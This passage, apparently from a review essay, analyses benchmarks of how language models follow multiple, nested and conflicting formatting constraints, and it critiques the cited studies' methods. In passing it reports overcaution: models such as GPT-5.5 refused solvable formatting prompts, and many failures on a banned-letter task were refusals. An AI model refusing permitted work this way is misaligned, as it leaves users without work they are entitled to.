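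In either case, many failures aren't random slips that might occur on any prompt. If they were, retrying would have fixed more of them. Retries also help only if the user has a program that can identify the successful answer.

### "Planning does nothing; output budget does"

In Vasileva's control for the planning test, which had a larger token allowance but no instruction to plan, DeepSeek's threshold rose to five constraints, from three in the original test. With each added constraint, it kept 87.7% of its per-constraint pass rate, up from 73.0%. At those rates, it would keep 59% of its starting pass rate at five constraints, compared with 28% in the original test.

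The larger allowance may have helped DeepSeek only by letting it finish its answer. In the original test, every model except Claude 4.7 Opus had 4,096 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. Vasileva notes that some models used up this allowance while reasoning or left the answer outside the required tags, so the grading program scored their reasoning too. A reasoning trace about how to avoid the letter "k" will very likely contain a "k" and fail, even if the model could have written a perfect answer.

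If each added constraint requires more drafting and counting, the reasoning trace grows until it fills the token allowance. The number of constraints at which compliance collapses then depends partly on the allowance the researcher chose. Gemini's missing reports in the long keyword tests show the same problem at a much larger scale.

Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's allowance from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth to second among the fifteen models. Vasileva says that its underlying capacity had not changed, which is surely right, since its weights were the same. But the published results use the larger allowance for Claude, which gives it four times as many tokens as its rivals.

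A larger allowance might also help a model think better, for example by leaving room for another draft. The DeepSeek result can't separate this benefit from that of finishing the answer. Researchers could separate the two by raising the allowance until nearly every answer is complete, then raising it again. Little of any further improvement could come from completing unfinished answers.

The result shows that telling models to plan adds little when they can already reason before answering, as all three models in that test can. It doesn't show that planning does nothing, because these models may already plan without being told to. A test on models that don't reason by default, such as the Llama models in the same benchmark, would give better evidence about planning itself. Even there, a written plan might not help because the model plans badly or doesn't follow the plan, as in the example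 of the two poems.

The paper's position also varies. In the discussion, Vasileva writes that it "remains open" whether step-by-step reasoning or breaking up the task would let models handle more constraints by planning explicitly. This more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

### Reasoning through nested constraints

Some prompts require coordination because their constraints are nested. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 600 such prompts, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0, a prompt might ask for a poem in lowercase. At depth 3, one prompt asks for a riddle as structured data with a field called "target_audience". That field must contain another called "Sources", a list of exactly three different items, the second in lowercase. If the model leaves out an outer field, the checking program also marks every constraint inside it as failed.

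These are the joint pass rates for five of the models:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept much accuracy at depth 3. Mao and Chen ran both with thinking effort set to high, and both models worked through the constraints in their reasoning traces before answering. GPT-5.5 wrote a passage about how to satisfy each one, while Claude usually began by copying them into a numbered list. Mao and Chen conclude that these models retain accuracy "precisely because they reason explicitly" about how the constraints fit together.

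The experiment doesn't establish that more thinking rescues dropped constraints, because neither model ran with thinking off. Elsewhere in the paper, Mao and Chen say that the advantage most likely comes from larger size and more training data. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, and it met every constraint in only 2.7% of the most deeply nested prompts. This suggests that explicit reasoning is not enough by itself, although DeepSeek-R1 is a much older model and did worse even without nesting.

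Mao and Chen also studied the order in which the models addressed the constraints in their traces. Claude's order was closer to finishing one branch before starting the next in 67% of the deepest prompts, and GPT-5.5's in 62%. In the rest, it was closer to going level by level. The branch-by-branch order might be a planning strategy, or the models may just have followed the text, since the example prompts are written roughly branch by branch. The researchers removed Claude's copied lists before measuring, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. They didn't report whether either order led to more successes.

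The number of requirements also changes with depth in these prompts. The published example at depth 0 has one requirement, and the depth 3 example has about six. From depth 1 to depth 3, GPT-5.5's joint pass rate fell from 49% to 35%, even though its per-constraint pass rate rose from 60% to 67%. Much of that decline could therefore come from having more constraints to pass at once. The steep drop between depth 0 and depth 1 is different, because the per-constraint rate also fell, from 95% to 60%. Some of that drop may come from the rule that a missing outer field fails everything inside it, so one mistake can count as several.

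## Why do some constraints survive loads that defeat others?

GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 required keywords in Arize's test, but it met all seven mixed constraints less than half the time in Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Most of this gap remains after correcting for the fact that Arize's figure is the pass rate for individual constraints, while Vasileva's is the rate of meeting all of them at once.

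If GPT-5.5 had followed each of the seven constraints as reliably as it included keywords, it would have met all of them in about 93% of its answers (0.99⁷). Vasileva's low token limit and GPT-5.5's refusals, which made up 17% of its failures on solvable prompts, may each explain some of the difference. But even within Vasileva's test, some constraints survived much better than others.

### Structure falls faster than wording

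These pass rates from the Constraint Saturation Evaluation are averages over fifteen models:

| Constraint | Alone | Across all loads |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include the given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
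| Never use a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% | 28% |

The top six constraints were about equally easy on their own, so their starting difficulty can't explain why they diverged. Vasileva expresses each constraint's decline as a share of its pass rate when it was the only constraint. Constraints on structure and order lost about 7.3% of that rate with each added constraint, while lexical constraints, which govern words and letters, lost about 3.6%.

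The planning-budget hypothesis predicts this difference, because structural constraints take more coordination than required words. Vasileva classes the first-letters rule as lexical, but it also fixes the number of sentences, and compliance with it fell about as much as compliance with the structural constraints. The simplest versions of the attention-dilution and fixed-memory-slot hypotheses don't predict the difference, because they treat all constraints alike.

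Even a model with unlimited planning might break structural constraints faster than others, though, because several of them restrict the same sentences and one wrong sentence count can violate more than one constraint.

Shortcuts help some constraints survive. Models met a constraint to include code blocks 91% of the time when it was the only constraint and 67% of the time across all loads. In 82% of the passing answers, the model wrote an empty code block. GPT-5.5 did this every time it passed.

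### Near misses

Vasileva proposes a more basic reason why constraints differ. This is the gap between partial and full compliance:

Δ = average partial score − pass rate

The gap Δ is 50 points (78.6% − 28.4%) for the ban on using a word twice, so models mostly complied but seldom did so throughout an answer. The gap is only 2 points for required words. Across the 36 types of constraint, those with wider gaps tended to have pass rates that fell faster as constraints were added (ρ = −0.584 between the gap and the change in pass rate per added constraint). Vasileva concludes that models need a limited resource to maintain a constraint throughout an answer, and that added constraints use it up.

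Errors that compound across words could produce the same correlation. If a model has a 99% chance of obeying a rule at each word of a 50-word answer, it obeys the rule throughout the answer 61% of the time. If extra constraints lower that chance to 98%, it does so only 36% of the time, although its partial score hardly changes. A required word, by contrast, has to appear only once, and the model has many chances to include it. So if errors within an answer are independent, constraints on every word should have both wide gaps and steep declines. This doesn't explain why extra constraints make the model less reliable at each word.

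Another problem with using the gap as a predictor is that Vasileva appears to calculate it over all loads. When near misses cause a constraint's decline, they also widen its gap, so the gap partly measures the decline it is supposed to predict. Baseline difficulty predicted the declines almost as well (ρ = 0.566).

### Why the banned letter looks immune

Vasileva lists the ban on using a particular letter among the constraints that decline fastest, and its 49-point gap is one of the widest. But Vasileva also lists it among three constraints that are immune to load, because models obeyed it 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 45% of the time when there were eight or more.

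Vasileva attributes this stability to survivorship, in which an average looks stable because the fragile cases have already failed. More than half of the answers broke the ban even when it was the only constraint, so mainly the sturdier ones were left to fail as constraints were added. GPT-5.5 broke the ban 58 times in the whole test, while DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it 628 times. A model that nearly always fails can't get much worse, and including it in the average can hide a decline in the others.

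Vasileva reports that 71% of violations came in the first fifth of the answer, and concludes that models use the banned letter almost at once or not at all. But violations would also start early if a model ignored the ban. A letter that makes up 4% of English text has an even chance of appearing within the first 17 letters, about 7% of the way through a 50-word answer. The median violation came 7.8% of the way through. This suggests that models barely applied the ban in many of the failing answers, and the timing doesn't show how load affects a model that does apply it.

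Some violations resulted from the way responses were graded. Of 5,267 failures, 989 were refusals in which the model used the banned letter while explaining why it couldn't comply. In another 210, the model broke the rule by restating it, as in "no letter 'k'". Extra constraints may make the ban easier to obey, since a limit of 40 to 60 words leaves fewer places for the letter to appear.

### Do prohibitions hold or decay?

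Mittal found that adding a second task reduced compliance with prohibitions less than compliance with requirements about how an answer should end. When the prompt also included an arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 17 percentage points in o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 50 in DeepSeek-V3.1. Compliance with a ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek, by 11 points, and compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall in any of the three. Each type had only six prompts, though each ran three times.

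*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In each trial, a model investigated a fault in a web application over many turns. At the second turn, it read a file of formatting rules, with three requirements and five prohibitions. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a full incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

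Gamage published results for each rule in four models. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. The table shows how compliance changed in the other three between reports written at turn 5 and at turn 25:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
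| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an "AUDIT-OK" tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |

Compliance decayed mostly for the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, to some extent for the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher at every turn tested. The title's claim about prohibitions in general therefore rests mainly on the bullet-point ban.

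The two experiments had similar results where they tested similar constraints. Bans on particular words held up well in both. The closing tag was the least reliable requirement in Gamage's test, at least in Nemotron and Qwen, which fits Mittal's result for closing phrases.

Mittal didn't include the prohibitions that decayed in Gamage's test. A model would normally use bullet points in an incident report, whereas it can easily do without the word "however". In Rana's experiment with forbidden words, the model likewise broke the ban mainly when it already strongly favoured the word. Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the contrast between bullet points and the incident number, because both rules count as "hard". But Gamage assigned those labels without measuring difficulty, and an incident report would naturally include the incident number.

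The tasks also differ. Mittal put both tasks into one prompt, which averaged fewer than 900 tokens. Mittal classified 169 of 187 failures as cases where the model followed the constraint in one part of its answer but not in another. One model listed exactly three names for a dog, as required, and then used four more bullet points to work out a sum. Text after the first task can easily break an exact count or a required ending, but it can't remove a required word, and it breaks a ban on a word only if it happens to use that word. Closing phrases could therefore fail most often without any loss of memory.

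In Gamage's test, the report came many turns after the rules, in conversations of up to about 35,000 tokens. The model's earlier responses also stayed in the context, where they served as examples of following the rule to begin with "STATUS:" and of breaking the ban on bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of these examples from that of distance from the rules.

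Mittal and Gamage use something like attention to explain opposite results. Mittal suggests that models keep following a ban because they can apply it at every token, but omit a required closing phrase because the instruction has less effect by the time the phrase is due. Gamage suggests that models stop following a ban because they have to override their usual behaviour at every token, but keep including a required phrase because their earlier responses reinforce it. Since this kind of explanation can be made to fit either result after the fact, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

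Gamage tested dilution more directly by adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, this lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen, as dilution by length predicts. For two other models, Gamage also tried slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools, with no cloud or security content. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, these caused only 38% as much extra rule-breaking as the cloud descriptions did, and in Llama 3.3 70B they caused none. If length alone were responsible, the monitoring descriptions should have caused at least as much rule-breaking as the cloud ones.

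### The line limit that collapsed

Models drop some constraints under load because another constraint pushes the text in the opposite direction. The 79-character line limit in Harada and colleagues' Python benchmark is probably an example. When the other five style rules also applied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with the limit collapsed and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 20%.

GPT-4o met the limit less often than Claude when it was the only rule, at 87%, but did far better when all six rules applied together. A general cap on how many instructions each model can follow wouldn't explain this, because Claude did better than GPT-4o with ten instructions on the writing tasks.

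A conflict with the required licence notice, which can add long lines of prose, would explain it better. A model can follow both rules by breaking the notice into shorter lines, but Claude may not have done so.

We can check whether one such clash could account for Claude's results. If the benchmark draws *n* of the six rules at random, the chance that both of these are among them is *n*(*n* − 1)/30. Suppose Claude always failed when both were present, and otherwise met each rule independently 95.6% of the time. (That was its average for the other five rules when it had all six.)

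| Number of rules | Both rules present | Predicted joint pass rate | Observed joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 29% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 1% |

A single pair of conflicting constraints therefore reproduces a decline that looks like overload. The match doesn't prove that the licence notice was responsible, because another rule that lengthens lines, such as the requirement to describe every function, could produce a similar curve. Comparing how often Claude kept to the limit with and without the notice would test whether the notice was responsible.

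### Competition, tension and contradiction

Constraints compete if they draw on the same limited resource inside the model, even though satisfying one doesn't make the text another requires harder to write. Kutomanov's word-replacement rules are the clearest example. Constraints are in tension if an answer can satisfy both but satisfying one makes the other harder to satisfy, as with the line limit and the licence notice. They contradict each other if no answer can satisfy both.

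Correlations between failures can miss conflicts between constraints. Vasileva found almost no pairs of constraints in which models tended to fail one when they passed the other. But if a model always adds the licence notice and breaks the line limit as a result, the conflict won't show up as a correlation, because the result for the notice never varies.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *VCIFBench*, looked for constraints that suffer in combination. They gave ten models 306 sets of instructions for tasks about short videos, and compared pass rates in short and long lists of constraints:

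| Constraint | At most 3 constraints | At least 6 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact closing phrase | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Exact number of sentences | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Given output language | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| Include certain content | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| Leave out certain content | 35.0% | 53.3% |
| Summarise | 21.7% | 30.0% |

Models followed some constraints more often in the longer lists, which suggests that the prompts differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues didn't assign constraints at random, so the table can't show how much of each change came from load. When they read the answers, they found that models often exceeded a length limit to fit in required details, or met the limit by leaving details out. Instructions to adopt a persona or tone also led models to add greetings and other extras that broke rules about exact openings and closings. Tension between constraints would cause failures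 in particular combinations like these, whereas competition would cause unrelated constraints to do harm too.

Mittal tested four pairs of constraints that seemed likely to be in tension. Only one pair, a word limit and an exact number of bullet points, did worse than an average pair in all three models. Combining them lowered the joint pass rate by 15 to 22 points. Part of that drop may come from each constraint being hard on its own. If failures were independent, the separate pass rates would predict joint rates of 72% for o4-mini, 65% for DeepSeek and 93% for Llama. The observed rates were about 71%, 58% and 80%, so only Llama shows much sign of tension beyond the difficulty of each constraint.

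When constraints contradict each other, the model has to break at least one, so a dropped constraint isn't evidence of limited capacity. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 consistent prompts and added constraints that contradicted the existing ones, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and then for at least ten. When asked whether such a prompt contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 87.3%, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when it was given a prompt with one or two conflicts and wasn't asked about them, it mentioned them only 45% of the time. GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases.

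A model that fails silently in this way may still be able to detect the conflict. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it asked for clarification on 96% of prompts with one conflict, up from 1%. But it also asked for clarification on 40% of prompts with no conflict. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues that used 100 impossible instructions about videos, models pointed out the problem in only 60 of 1,000 answers.

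When two constraints contradict each other, which one a model follows depends partly on their order. He et al. placed the added constraint either before or after the one it contradicted, and models were more likely to follow each constraint when it came later. This would happen if models attended more to recent text, but also if they treated a later instruction as a correction.

The type of constraint matters too, but requirements don't always beat prohibitions. Among the answers to impossible instructions that Xu and colleagues examined, 25 clearly favoured one or the other, and 23 of those followed the requirement. Vasileva's impossible prompts gave mixed results. When a prompt required a word that contained a banned letter, such as "telephone" with a ban on "e", models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a prompt required numbers with a given sum but banned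 digits, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never produced the sum. In both cases, models broke the constraint that would have taken their writing further from ordinary prose, which is full of common letters and contains few digits. A model's usual way of writing predicts which constraint it will follow, while none of the explanations based on attention, memory or planning do.
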